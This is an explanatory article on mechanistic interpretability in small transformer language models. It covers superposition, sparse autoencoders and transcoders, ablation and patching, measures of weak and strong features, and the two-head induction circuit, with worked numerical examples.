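# Weak and strong features and algorithmic circuits in small language models

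## Features, circuits and the experiments that test them

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each position, it gives every token in the vocabulary a score as the possible next token. Engineers choose the training procedure and the data, but nobody writes the rules the trained model uses to compute these scores. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover those rules from the model's weights and internal activity.

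Much of what researchers know in detail comes from small transformers. The transformer is the architecture behind nearly all current language models, and "small" here means having a few hundred thousand to a few hundred million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Researchers have worked out, fully or partly, how such models continue a repeated sequence, add two numbers, choose the right name in a sentence or close a bracket in a line of code. They explain these abilities in terms of features and circuits. A feature is a pattern in a model's internal activity, usually a direction in the space of possible activity, that represents some property of the input or some step of the computation. A circuit is a set of connected parts of the model that carries out a particular task.

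### A short text inside a transformer

Given the words "Keep this in", a competent model predicts "mind". The model splits the words into three tokens and looks up a vector for each, called the token's embedding. The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream at that token's position. The residual stream is a vector, some hundreds of numbers long in a small model, that every layer reads from and adds its output to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel. It is the sum of the embedding and everything the layers have added so far, and does no processing of its own, so one can calculate how much each part contributed. Multiplying the matrix through which one part writes by the matrix through which a later part reads gives the direct connection between the two, called their virtual weights.

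Attention layers move information between positions. Each consists of several heads working in parallel, and a head has two separable parts. The query-key part determines where the head looks. It computes a query vector from the stream at the current position and a key vector at every position up to that one, takes the dot product of the query with each key, and converts the results into shares that add up to one. At "in", a head might place 0.8 of its attention on "Keep" and divide the rest. The output-value part determines what the head copies from the positions it attends to. In symbols, the head adds to the stream at position i the vector

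Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ · W_O W_V xⱼ

where Aᵢⱼ is the share of attention that position i gives to position j, xⱼ is the stream at j, and W_V and W_O are the matrices through which the head reads and writes.

In a one-layer model that has only attention heads, the query-key part of a head handles the pair "keep" and "in", and the output-value part handles the pair "keep" and "mind", but nothing handles all three words together. Elhage and colleagues point out that a head that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must therefore also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". They often found such errors when they read the weights.

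MLP layers, which ordinary transformers have after each attention layer, can correct such errors. They process each position separately. An MLP neuron takes a weighted sum of the stream's values, passes it through a nonlinear function such as ReLU (which sets negative values to zero), multiplies a fixed vector by the result, and adds that vector to the stream. Once a head has copied information about "keep" to the position of "in", a neuron there can respond to the two words together but not to either alone, and so raise the score of "mind" without raising that of "bay".

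After the last layer, a final matrix converts the stream at "in" into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. Since the stream is a sum, each logit is also a sum, apart from a rescaling step called layer normalisation. If the embedding contributes 1 to the logit of "mind", the head 2.5 and the MLP layer 0.5, the logit is 4. The model then converts the logits into probabilities, and the difference between two logits determines the ratio of their probabilities. A token whose logit is 4 higher than another's is e⁴, or about 55, times as likely. Most experiments on circuits measure a difference between logits.

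### What counts as a feature or a circuit

Researchers have not settled on one definition of a feature. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) set two conditions in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*: the feature's activity must predict the presence of some concept, and changing that activity must change the behaviour connected with the concept. The second condition excludes information that an observer can read from a layer but that the model never uses. A pattern that meets both conditions may still be only one of several through which the model represents the concept. Researchers usually assume that each concept corresponds to a single direction, and most of the tools below depend on this assumption, but it does not hold for every concept. Under that assumption, the projection of the layer's activity onto the direction measures approximately how strongly the feature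 is present on a given token. The projection alone does not show how much the feature changes the model's output, which is another sense of strength.

A circuit can be drawn as a network whose nodes are attention heads, MLP neurons or features, and whose edges are the routes by which one node's output reaches another. Some researchers look for the circuit behind a capability and test it on a set of prompts that call for it, while others trace what happened on a single prompt. Most of the classic cases in small models take the first approach, so their claims apply to average behaviour over a chosen set of texts.

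### Superposition

The single neuron is the natural place to look for features because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which distinguishes neurons from other directions in an MLP layer. The residual stream has no such special directions, since rotating it together with all the matrices that read from it and write to it would not change the model's behavior. Yet many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several things with no evident connection.

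*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) offered an explanation and demonstrated it in small networks. The researchers trained the networks to compress a list of feature values into a shorter vector and then recover the list. With five features and two dimensions, a network whose features were always active kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the other three. When the researchers made the features rare, the network stored more than two in overlapping directions, an arrangement called superposition. This depended on the nonlinear ReLU at the network's output; without it, the same network never stored more than one feature per dimension.

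The smallest case of superposition stores two features in one number. In an example from *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the theory by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), feature A adds 1 to the number and feature B subtracts 1. Applying a ReLU to the number recovers A, and applying it to the number's negative recovers B. This fails only when both features are active, because they cancel to 0, as if neither were active. If each feature is independently active on 1% of inputs, both are active on one input in 10,000, and the ReLU read-out captures about 99% of the variance of each feature. The best linear read-out captures 50%, however rare the features are.

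With three features in two dimensions, the directions can be 120 degrees apart. Each active feature then makes the other two appear active at minus one half. This false signal is called interference, and a ReLU removes it. If the two dimensions are neurons, the three features can't each have their own neuron. Even if one direction lies along the first neuron's axis, the other two each involve both neurons. Overlap does the least harm between features that rarely occur together, which may be why one neuron can respond to such different things.

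Polysemantic neurons are not enough to establish superposition. If two features each have their own neuron, rotating both feature directions by 45 degrees makes both neurons polysemantic, but the directions remain at right angles and no information is lost. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition by whether feature directions overlap and whether the features can be read back, without reference to neurons. Barez and colleagues add that polysemantic neurons can arise in training even when there are enough neurons for all the features, and they treat superposition in large language models as an unconfirmed hypothesis. Superposition is established in the toy models because the researchers put the features in themselves.

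### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

If a layer's activity is a sum of a few directions from a long list, one can try to learn the list. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train for this purpose on the recorded activity of the first. It takes a vector of activity h and computes

z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The encoder, in the upper line, gives each entry in the list an activation, which is zero for most entries on any one token. The decoder multiplies each activation by the corresponding direction, a column of W_dec, and adds up the results. Training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ|zᵢ|, the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty on the total activation. A larger λ leaves fewer features active. Researchers usually fix the length of the decoder's columns, since otherwise training could reduce the penalty by making the activations small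 and the columns long. The penalty also makes the activations of clearly present features too small, which later designs correct.

An SAE does not explain the part of the model's activity that it fails to reconstruct. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on Pythia-70M, a 70-million-parameter model, with 64 times as many features as the activity had dimensions. The SAEs still left 1% to 15% of the variance unexplained, and the researchers kept this error in their circuits as a separate node so that it stayed visible.

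An SAE describes the activity at one place in the model and leaves open how an MLP layer turns one set of features into the next. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, developed a tool for that step. A transcoder has the same encoder and decoder, but it receives the MLP layer's input x, and its training target is the layer's output:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

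TC(x) = W_dec z + b_dec

with the loss ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ Σ|zᵢ|. The gain lies in the connections. Where transcoders stand in for the MLP layers, the direct contribution of an earlier feature to a later one is the earlier feature's activation times the dot product of its decoder vector with the later feature's encoder vector. The activation varies with the text and the dot product does not, so part of the circuit can be read from the weights alone. For one feature in the first layer of GPT-2 small, a 120-million-parameter model from OpenAI, the tokens with the strongest direct connection included "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggests a feature for Polish and neighbouring surnames before anyone has run the model on a sentence.

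Dunefsky and colleagues also compared transcoders and SAEs without knowing which features came from which. They found 41 of 50 transcoder features from the 410-million-parameter Pythia model interpretable, compared with 38 of 50 SAE features. The difference is too small to rank the tools, but it suggests that transcoders make connections readable without making features less interpretable.

Recent evidence has weakened the case for replacing neurons, which can no longer be presumed the wrong unit to start from. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), Shabalin and Piotrowski examined 13 published transcoders and found that many of their features closely match single MLP neurons in both what they read and what they write. Such features made up 58% of all feature activations in the late layers of a one-billion-parameter Gemma model and 83% in those of a 27-billion-parameter one,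 but almost none in early layers. These features also reappeared most reliably when the researchers retrained a transcoder from a different random start. Transcoders kept an advantage on narrow concepts: for a sample of two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature fired on the right phrase 76% of the time, and the best neuron almost never did. The findings may not carry over to GPT-2 and Pythia, which are older than all the models compared and have a different type of MLP layer.

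### Removing parts and swapping them

A list of texts on which a feature fires shows only what the feature correlates with. To learn whether the model uses the feature, researchers intervene on it while the model runs.

Ablation removes a part of the model by overwriting its activity. Zero ablation sets the activity to zero. This is simple, but it may put the model in a state that never occurs in normal use, in which case some of the damage comes from giving later layers unusual input. Mean ablation replaces the activity with its average over a set of prompts, which preserves what the prompts have in common and deletes what distinguishes them. Resampling replaces the activity with its value on another prompt. The model does produce this value in normal use, but the value carries information from the other prompt.

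Activation patching uses that last property on purpose. Researchers choose two prompts that differ in one respect, run the model on both, and copy one part's activity from the second run into the first. Marks and colleagues give the example of "The teacher" and "The teachers", with the logarithm of the probability of "are" minus that of "is" as the measure m. The effect of a part a is then

m(clean prompt, with a set to its value on the other prompt) − m(clean prompt)

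Suppose m is −3 on "The teacher", so the model favors "is", and m rises to −1 when we replace one neuron's value with its value on "The teachers". The neuron has an effect of 2, and it probably encodes whether the subject is singular or plural, because nothing else differs between the prompts. How informative patching is depends on the pair of prompts. If the second prompt had been "A dog", the neuron's effect could reflect any of several differences.

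Researchers assemble a circuit from the parts with large effects, then test it in two ways. They ablate everything else to see whether the circuit is sufficient on its own, and they ablate the circuit to see whether the model fails without it.

Imagine a set of sentences on which the whole model gives the correct verb a logit 4 higher than the incorrect one, on average. With only the circuit running the difference is 3.5, and with the circuit removed it is 0.5. Marks and colleagues define faithfulness as

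(m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where C is the circuit, M the whole model and ∅ the model with every part ablated. If the fully ablated model has no preference between the verbs, the circuit scores 3.5/4, or 0.875, and what remains without it scores 0.5/4, or 0.125. The ideal scores would be 1 and 0. In terms of probability, a lead of 4 makes the correct verb 55 times as likely as the incorrect one, a lead of 3.5 makes it 33 times as likely, and a lead of 0.5 only 1.6 times.

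| What runs | Logit difference | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 4 | 1 |
| Circuit alone | 3.5 | 0.875 |
| Model without the circuit | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| Everything ablated | 0 | 0 |

The two answers do not always agree as closely as they do here. If a model has two mechanisms that can each do the same job, a circuit containing one of them passes the test of sufficiency, but removing that circuit changes nothing. Conversely, a head may supply information the model needs but produce no correct answers by itself. The average can also mislead, since a difference of 3.5 could come from a circuit that scores 7 on half the sentences and 0 on the other half. The scores also depend on the type of ablation. If the fully ablated model still favoured the correct verb by 0.3, the same measurements would give 0.86 and 0.05. Researchers disagree about how much circuits change with such choices.

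### Why researchers use small models

GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 attention heads, few enough that a researcher can ablate all 144 heads one at a time, and even all 10,296 pairs, on an ordinary set of prompts. For larger models or finer units, researchers use the model's gradients to estimate the effect of every part at once. According to Marks and colleagues, the method that needs the least compute underestimates the effects in the earliest layers. They could use a more accurate version because their models were small.

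Some tasks, such as addition on a clock face and matching brackets, also have a known correct algorithm. Researchers can compare the circuit with that algorithm and construct inputs on which a shortcut would give a different answer. No such standard exists for most of what large models do. Findings from small models may or may not hold in larger ones. Barez and colleagues judge that similar patterns of computation recur across models of different sizes, but they see less support for the idea that the internal representations are the same.

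Even the smallest models contain a lot to read. Elhage and colleagues reduced one-layer models without MLP layers to tables that list, for each head, how every token affects the score of every other. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each table has 2.5 billion entries. They compared the result to a giant linear regression, in which every step is understandable but there is far too much for anyone to hold in mind.

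## What makes a feature weak or strong

Researchers use "weak" and "strong" for at least three different quantities: how large a feature's value is on a token, how much of a layer's activity it accounts for, and how much the model's output depends on it. A feature can rank high on one of these and low on another, so calling a feature weak means little unless we know how the researchers measured it.

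### Three measures

Activation strength is the size of a feature's value on a given token, which in an SAE is the entry zᵢ. A feature for Arabic script might have the value 8 in the middle of an Arabic sentence, 0.3 on a stray punctuation mark and 0 in English text. The values of different features are comparable only if all the decoder's columns have the same length.

Representational strength is the share of the variance in a layer's activity that a feature accounts for. It is measured over a whole set of texts, so it depends on how often the feature is active as well as how large its values are. If a feature has the value v on a fraction p of tokens and 0 elsewhere, its variance is p(1 − p)v². A feature with a value of 10 on one token in a thousand has a variance of about 0.1, less than half the 0.25 of a feature with a value of 1 on half of all tokens.

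A feature's causal effect is the change in the model's output when researchers remove or alter the feature. They can measure it on the logits or on the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The same change in a logit can change the loss by very different amounts. Suppose a feature raises one token's logit by 2.3, which multiplies that token's odds by ten. If the token is correct and has a probability of 0.5, removing the feature lowers the probability to 0.09 and raises the loss from 0.7 to 2.4. If the token is wrong and has a probability of one in 100,000, removing the feature lowers the probability to one in a million, and the loss falls by about 0.00001.

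A small example shows how far the measures can diverge. Suppose a layer contains two features. Feature A is +3 or −3 and feature B is +1 or −1, each with equal probability and independently of the other, so their variances are 9 and 1. The next layer computes

y = A/3 + B

and y is the correct answer. A accounts for 90% of the layer's variance. Yet each feature contributes +1 or −1 to the output, and replacing either with its average, 0, makes the output wrong by exactly 1 on every input.

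| | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|
| Size of its value | 3 | 1 |
| Share of the layer's variance | 90% | 10% |
| Change in the output when removed | 1 | 1 |
| Rise in the squared error when removed | 1 | 1 |
| Change in the output when its value shifts by 1 | 1/3 | 1 |

A shift along B changes the output three times as much as an equal shift along A, because the next layer gives B the larger weight. Summarising the layer by its most variable direction would keep 90% of the layer's variance but lose half the variance of the output.

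### Activation strength in a one-layer model

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) studied activation strength in a small transformer with one attention layer and one MLP layer of 512 neurons. The researchers trained the transformer on 100 billion tokens of text, then trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 features on 8 billion activation vectors from the MLP layer. Most of their results concern an SAE with 4,096 features. They also trained a second transformer that differed only in its random seed and looked for the same features in it.

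In this model, a feature's activation strength is nearly proportional to its causal effect on the logits. Only a linear map and the rescaling of layer normalisation lie between the MLP layer and the logits, so a feature's contribution to each token's logit is its activation times a fixed logit weight. In deeper models, later layers can amplify a feature, cancel it or leave it unused, and Bricken and colleagues concede that the link between large activations and large effects is only a conjecture in such models.

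One feature in the list fires on Arabic script, including text in Farsi and Urdu. The researchers could check this feature automatically because the script has its own characters. They scored each token by how much more probable it is in Arabic script than in the whole dataset, and calculated the share of Arabic tokens at each activation level. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens and 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. The share rises from 25% where the feature is barely active to 98% where its activation is above 5. Most tokens with very weak activation are therefore not Arabic, but Arabic is still about 190 times as common among them as in the training data.

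Removing the feature from a short Arabic passage made the model worse at predicting every token in Arabic script and better at predicting the full stop, which other scripts share. The effects were larger where the feature was more active. When the researchers set the feature to its highest observed value while the model continued a list of numbers, the model produced text that matched their interpretation of the feature. No single neuron is equivalent to the feature. The neuron whose activity follows it most closely responds to a mixture of languages, of which Arabic is a small part. The second transformer, by contrast, had a feature whose activations correlated with the original's at 0.91.

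A feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as letters, digits and two symbols, looks worse on a similar test, where its activation correlates at only 0.38 with the automatic score, compared with 0.74 for the Arabic feature. The correlation is low largely because the score also picks out hexadecimal numbers, for which the model has another feature. The SAE also divides base64 among three features, one that fires mostly on letters, one on digits, and one on base64 that encodes ordinary text. The digit feature predicts the next token more precisely than the letter feature does, because the tokenizer would have merged two digits in a row into one token, so the token after a lone digit is not a digit. In the list of 512 features, a single feature covers all three cases. How strongly a feature fires on a given token therefore depends partly on how long a list the researchers chose.

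A feature's effect on the logits can also differ from its effect on the loss. Each of the two transformers has a feature that fires on "pone", an abbreviation of the journal name PLOS ONE in citations, and raises the logit of the full stop that follows. The features' activations correlate at 0.98, but their logit weights correlate negatively. Only the full stop has a large weight in both models. The remaining weights look like interference from superposition, and Bricken and colleagues suggest that they do little harm because other parts of the model have already made those tokens implausible.

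An SAE can also find features in a model that has learned nothing. When the researchers shuffled the entries of each weight matrix and trained an SAE on the result, it still produced many single-token features, along with others they could not interpret. Such activation patterns come from the text. An interpretable effect on the logits is better evidence that the model has learned a feature, because the SAE is trained only on the layer's activity and so can't have produced that effect.

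To test how well the features capture the layer as a whole, Bricken and colleagues replaced the MLP layer's activity with the SAE's reconstruction. With 4,096 features, the reconstruction preserved 79% of the improvement in loss that the layer provides. With 131,072, it preserved 94.5%. The researchers warn against reading these percentages as the share of the model that is understood, because they expect a long tail of features in which each further gain requires many more of them.

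### Features that trigger one another through the text

A feature's effect can last beyond the token on which it fires. The base64 feature raises the probability of tokens such as "Qg" and "zA". If the model generates one of them, the feature fires again on the new token, and the string continues.

Bricken and colleagues found longer chains of this kind and compared them to finite state automata, simple machines that move between a fixed set of states according to rules. In names such as ARRAY_MAX_VALUE, one feature fires on words in capitals and makes an underscore more likely, while another fires on underscores and makes a word in capitals more likely. Two features also alternate in Tamil, because the tokenizer splits most Tamil characters into two tokens. One feature fires on the first token and predicts the second, and the other fires on the second and predicts the first token of the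 next character. Four features together can produce a fragment of HTML with tags, line breaks and indentation.

These chains differ from circuits because one feature connects to the next through the generated text. The model learned each feature separately to predict the next token, and the features link up because real text contains the same sequences. Simple chains appear in the list of 512 features and become more complicated in longer lists, as the features split. Only the longer lists show chains that reproduce a memorised phrase, such as the words "FITNESS FOR A PARTICULAR PURPOSE" from software licences.

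Measuring the loss on existing text after an ablation therefore misses part of what such a feature does. It can show how much worse the model predicts the next token, but not how the generated text would have continued after a different choice.

### Are weak activations noise?

Many neurons seem to respond to one thing in the texts that activate them most, but respond to other topics at lower activations. To avoid being misled this way about features, Bricken and colleagues divided each feature's activation range into 11 equal intervals and sampled texts from all of them. One author scored 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons without knowing which were features and which were neurons. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, and anything above 8 counted as quite interpretable. A feature's higher intervals fit its overall interpretation better than its lower ones.

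Bricken and colleagues suggest that a learned direction may lie at a slight angle to the correct one. This would affect weak activations most. Suppose an SAE's direction for feature A is off by 10 degrees, towards an unrelated feature B at right angles to A. Its reading is then 0.98 times the value of A plus 0.17 times the value of B. A value of 5 for A alone gives a reading of 4.9, while a value of 5 for B alone gives 0.9. Texts with a reading near 5 will nearly all contain A, but those with a reading near 1 will mix weak cases of A with clear cases of B.

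Interference from superposition would add false readings even if every direction were right. An SAE can reduce this interference by reading a feature along one direction, its encoder vector, and writing it along another, its decoder vector. Neel Nanda found signs of this when he repeated the study on another one-layer model in *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper* (2023). The median cosine between a feature's encoder and decoder vectors was 0.5, or an angle of 60 degrees. A feature's activation is therefore a reading that partly avoids other features, not simply the length of the feature's own vector in the layer.

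However, some weak activations that fail an automatic test are correct. Bricken and colleagues also studied a feature for DNA sequences, long strings of the letters A, C, G and T. When the feature was weakly active, the text often failed the test for DNA. The researchers read a sample of these cases, and in all but two the feature did indicate DNA, but in a form that the test did not cover, such as triplets separated by spaces. The feature also fired on the characters that introduce a sequence, as in "5'-TCT". Those characters are not DNA, but removing the feature there made the model worse at predicting the letters that followed.

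In July 2024, the open-source research group EleutherAI studied weak activations across many more features, mainly in GPT-2. A language model, Llama 3 70B, read texts that activated a feature and wrote an explanation of the feature. A scoring model then used the explanation to try to pick out which new texts activated the feature. The activating texts came in equal numbers from each tenth of the activation range. The scoring model did worst on the weakest activations, especially for SAEs with fewer features.

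Part of this decline comes from the explanations rather than the features. Explanations written only from the strongest examples tended to be too narrow. For example, a feature might fire on "stop" after either "don't" or "won't", while its explanation mentions only "don't". Explanations written from examples across the whole range of activation strengths scored better on weak activations. The experiment can't show how much of the remaining decline is noise, because a feature whose weak activations follow a subtle rule would also score badly.

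A feature's activating texts may also not show what it does. In a circuit that Marks and colleagues had traced in a Pythia model, EleutherAI found a feature that fired on prepositions, conjunctions and punctuation with no visible pattern. Its logit weights were easy to interpret, because the feature raised the scores of "she", "her" and "herself". It can be explained as a feature that promotes female pronouns only by looking at this effect.

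### Whether a feature fires when it should

Specificity measures whether the expected content is present when the feature fires. Sensitivity measures the converse, whether the feature fires when that content is present. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) defines it as the probability that a feature activates on texts similar to those known to activate it.

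To measure a feature's sensitivity, the researchers gave a language model 15 texts that activate the feature and asked for 10 new texts of the same kind. The sensitivity score is the fraction of new texts on which the feature fires. This method doesn't use a written description of the feature, so a bad description can't cause a low score. It does require the new texts to be similar enough to the activating examples. To check this, the researchers showed human judges texts on which features had failed to fire, alongside real examples. The judges called 79% of the failed texts indistinguishable from the activating examples, compared with 83% of further real examples.

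Tian and colleagues applied the method to an SAE with about a million features, trained on Gemma 2 2B, a model with two billion parameters. Most features scored well. Of 1,347 features that an automatic test rated highly interpretable, 82 (6%) fired on at most half of the new texts, and 23 (2%) fired on at most a fifth. These figures may make SAEs look better than they are, because the researchers excluded rare features and those that needed a long context, keeping only about a fifth of the sample.

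Average sensitivity fell as SAEs grew, from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 with a million. The decline also appeared across seven designs of smaller SAE, including those trained on the 160-million-parameter Pythia model. One known cause is feature absorption, in which a general feature, such as one for mathematics, doesn't fire when a narrower one, such as one for algebra, already does. This happens because training penalizes activations.

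In a sample of texts, the Arabic feature failed to fire on five instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic equivalent of "the". Another Arabic feature was active in exactly those places, so the model's activity still carried the information, but the SAE represented it with a different feature. A zero from one feature is therefore weak evidence that the property is absent from the layer, and removing that feature may leave much of the model's handling of the property intact.

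### Representational strength

Studies of SAEs start from directions in the activity and ask what they stand for. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, went the other way. They chose properties of the input, trained networks to report them, and measured how much of a layer's activity each property explained. Their measure is

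R² = 1 − E‖φ(x) − W f(x)‖² / E‖φ(x)‖²

where φ(x) is the layer's activity on input x with the average subtracted, f(x) is the value of the property, W is the best linear prediction of the activity from the property, and E is the average over inputs. If the property determines the activity completely, R² is 1. If it gives no help in predicting the activity, R² is 0.

The simplest experiment used a four-layer network without attention. Each input was a list of 32 binary digits. The network had to report an easy feature, which was just the value of one digit, and a hard one, which was whether the sum of four other digits was odd or even:

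easy = A

hard = (W + X + Y + Z) mod 2

The remaining digits were noise. The hard feature is difficult because a network given only three of its four digits can still only guess. The easy and hard features were statistically independent, each had its own output, and the trained network computed both perfectly on new inputs. They therefore played the same role once computed. Yet *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in the last layer before the output, and the hard feature about 5%.

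The order of learning accounts for part of the gap. Networks learn the easy feature almost at once, and its share of the variance keeps growing long after they have learned it. That share grows fastest while they are learning the hard feature. Lampinen and colleagues reversed the order by training the network on the hard feature first and adding the easy one only after the network had learned the hard one. This narrowed the gap but did not close it.

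The other part comes from the number of ways to compute a hard feature. To determine whether exactly one of two digits is 1, a network can check that at least one is 1 and that they are not both 1. It can also check whether only the first is 1 or only the second is. Each method affects the layer differently, and a regression on the final answer captures only some of these effects. The researchers therefore gave each of the 16 combinations of the four digits its own label and measured how much variance the labels explained together. A large gap remained in networks that had learned both features at once, but it disappeared in networks that had learned the hard feature first, where in some cases the hard feature explained slightly more variance.

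Other properties of the training data had similar effects. A feature present in 10% of the examples explained less variance than an equally difficult one present in 50%, although the network's outputs were perfectly accurate for both. In small transformers trained to output several features of an input string in sequence, the features output earlier generally explained more variance. In transformers trained on sentences from an artificial English grammar, the identity of a noun explained far more variance than whether it was singular or plural, probably because identity had more possible values.

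The bias towards simple features has exceptions. In transformers trained to classify strings of brackets, the simplest feature dominated just before the output, but the maximum depth of nesting explained the most variance in the part of the model that read the string. One type of image network favoured shape over colour, although colour was easier to learn. In the small network, combining the Adam optimiser with dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, slightly favoured the hard feature by the end. These exceptions make the bias hard to correct for in a model whose features are unknown.

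### How variance misleads an analysis

Principal component analysis, a standard way to simplify a layer, finds the directions along which its activity varies most. In a plot of the first two components, the small network's activity formed two clusters that corresponded to the easy feature, and the hard feature was not visible. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only those two components, the network's accuracy stayed perfect on the easy feature but fell to chance on the hard one. Accuracy on the hard feature recovered only when they kept at least four components.

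Comparisons between models have the same weakness. Representational similarity analysis compares two networks by checking whether pairs of inputs that produce similar activity in one also do so in the other. This method found a network trained on both an easy task and a hard task to be very similar to one trained only on the easy task. In some comparisons, networks trained on the same hard tasks resembled one another less than they resembled networks trained on easy tasks.

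SAEs may inherit the bias, as Lampinen and colleagues point out, because their training minimises squared error. In the example with variances of 9 and 1, leaving out A costs nine times as much error as leaving out B. The penalty on activations makes this worse. Suppose a feature is present with value v and has a direction at right angles to all others. The SAE chooses the activation z that minimises

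(v − z)² + λz

The best choice is v − λ/2 if v is larger than λ/2, and 0 otherwise. With λ = 2, a value of 3 becomes 2, and a value of 1 becomes 0. The calculation doesn't depend on what the model does with the feature. In GPT-2 small, this raises the question of whether SAEs leave out low-magnitude features that a real circuit needs.

Lampinen and colleagues confirmed that the low-variance feature affected the network's output. They took the difference between the average activity with a feature present and with it absent, then added multiples of that difference to the network's activity or subtracted them. Moving the activity along the easy feature's direction reversed the network's answer about that feature on every input and did not change its other answers. The same held for the hard feature, unless the intervention was extremely large. Reversing the answers about the hard feature took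 a smaller change, as expected from the arithmetic for feature B.

High variance makes a feature easier for later learning to pick up, even if the original network uses strong and weak features equally. In one experiment, a new classifier was trained on the layer's activity, with a label that the easy and hard features predicted equally well. When both were good predictors, the classifier relied mainly on the easy one.

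### What each measure can miss

Researchers who draw a circuit usually leave out features below some threshold, so it matters whether the weak ones are noise. A low value is information if the model encodes something by the size of the value, as it can for nesting depth in brackets. Other weak features may be needed only on difficult inputs. Lampinen and colleagues cite work by Friedman and colleagues, who simplified transformers by keeping only the top principal components of the vectors that determine where a head attends. The simplified models were accurate on inputs like those in training but failed on harder ones. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the discarded components held complex features that the full model needed for the harder inputs, in which case a test on ordinary text would not have revealed the problem.

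Variance also includes activity that cannot affect the model's output. The model in Nanda's replication has 2,048 MLP neurons, but the layer writes to a residual stream with only 512 dimensions. The matrix that connects them must therefore discard at least 1,536 dimensions (75%) of the neurons' activity. A feature confined to those dimensions could have large activations and account for much of the variance, yet removing it would not change the model's output. Nanda concluded that researchers would do better to train SAEs on the MLP layer's output than on its neurons.

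A feature can look indispensable or negligible depending on the texts used to measure its causal effect. An average over many texts can hide the effect of a feature that matters in only a few of them. If removing the Arabic feature raised the loss by 1 on every token of Arabic script and had no effect elsewhere, the average loss over the whole dataset would rise by only 0.0013, even though the damage on Arabic text would be severe.

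Interventions also test only the features that researchers have already identified. In their later paper, Lampinen and colleagues note that researchers usually find candidates with regression, clustering or principal components, all of which favour high-variance features. A large enough intervention on a strong feature can also override a weaker one that normally contributes to the same behaviour, leading researchers to mistake one of several mechanisms for the only one.

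## Continuing a repeated sequence: the induction circuit

If a text contains the token A followed by B, and A appears again, B is a good guess for the next token. This rule, called induction, works for any pair of tokens, even pairs that never occurred together in training. Elhage and colleagues found that two-layer transformers without MLP layers implement it with two attention heads, one in each layer.

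### The circuit on five tokens

In the sequence "owl fig cup tin owl", each word is one token. Nothing in ordinary English links "owl" to "fig", so the only reason to predict "fig" next is that it followed "owl" the first time.

The first-layer head is a previous-token head. At each position, it attends to the previous position and writes that position's token into the residual stream. At position 2, the stream then contains "fig", from the embedding, and a record that "owl" came before it.

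The second-layer head is the induction head. At position 5 it computes its query from the current token, "owl", and its keys from the records the first head has written. Only position 2 has a matching record. Suppose a match gives a score of 5 and everything else gives 0:

| Position | Token | Recorded previous token | Score | Share of attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | owl | none | 0 | 0.007 |
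| 2 | fig | owl | 5 | 0.974 |
| 3 | cup | fig | 0 | 0.007 |
| 4 | tin | cup | 0 | 0.007 |
| 5 | owl | tin | 0 | 0.007 |

The head matches on the recorded token but copies the token at the position itself, which is "fig". If full attention to a token would add 4 to its logit, "fig" gains 3.9, and "cup" and "tin" gain 0.03 each. If all three started with equal logits, "fig" becomes about 48 times as likely as either of the others. If "fig" does come next, the same steps lead to position 3 and the prediction "cup", so the circuit can repeat a whole passage. When no record matches, the heads that Elhage and colleagues studied attend to a special token at the start of the text and contribute almost nothing.

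Researchers call it composition when one head reads what an earlier head has written. The later head can read it through its queries, its keys or its values, and the induction head uses its keys. The part of its score that does the matching is

score(i, j) = xᵢᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K W_O′ W_V′ xⱼ₋₁

where xᵢ is the embedding of the current token and xⱼ₋₁ that of the token before position j. W_Q and W_K are the induction head's query and key matrices, and the primed matrices belong to the previous-token head. The product of the four matrices is a virtual weight between the two heads. The circuit works if this product gives a high score to a token paired with itself and a low score to other pairs.

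### Why one layer is not enough

If "owl" and "cup" swap places, the sequence becomes "cup fig owl tin owl", and the right continuation becomes "tin". In a one-layer model, the key at a position depends only on the token there and the position itself. "Fig" is at position 2 and "tin" at position 4 in both sequences, and the query comes from "owl" at position 5 in both. A head must therefore divide its attention between "fig" and "tin" in the same ratio each time, so it can't favour the right one in both sequences. The two-layer circuit can favour the right one each time because the record of "owl" moves from position 2 to position 4.

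One-layer models do copy, but more crudely. In the one-layer model that Elhage and colleagues examined, 10 of the 12 heads mainly raised the scores of the tokens they attended to, which were ones that often follow the current token in the training data. Some of these heads come close to induction when the tokenizer splits a word differently depending on whether a space precedes it. For example, "Ralph" is a single token after a space but is split into "R" and "alph" without one. Such a head looks back from "R" to an earlier "Ralph" and predicts "alph". This works only for pairs the head learned in training, so it would not help with "owl" and "fig".

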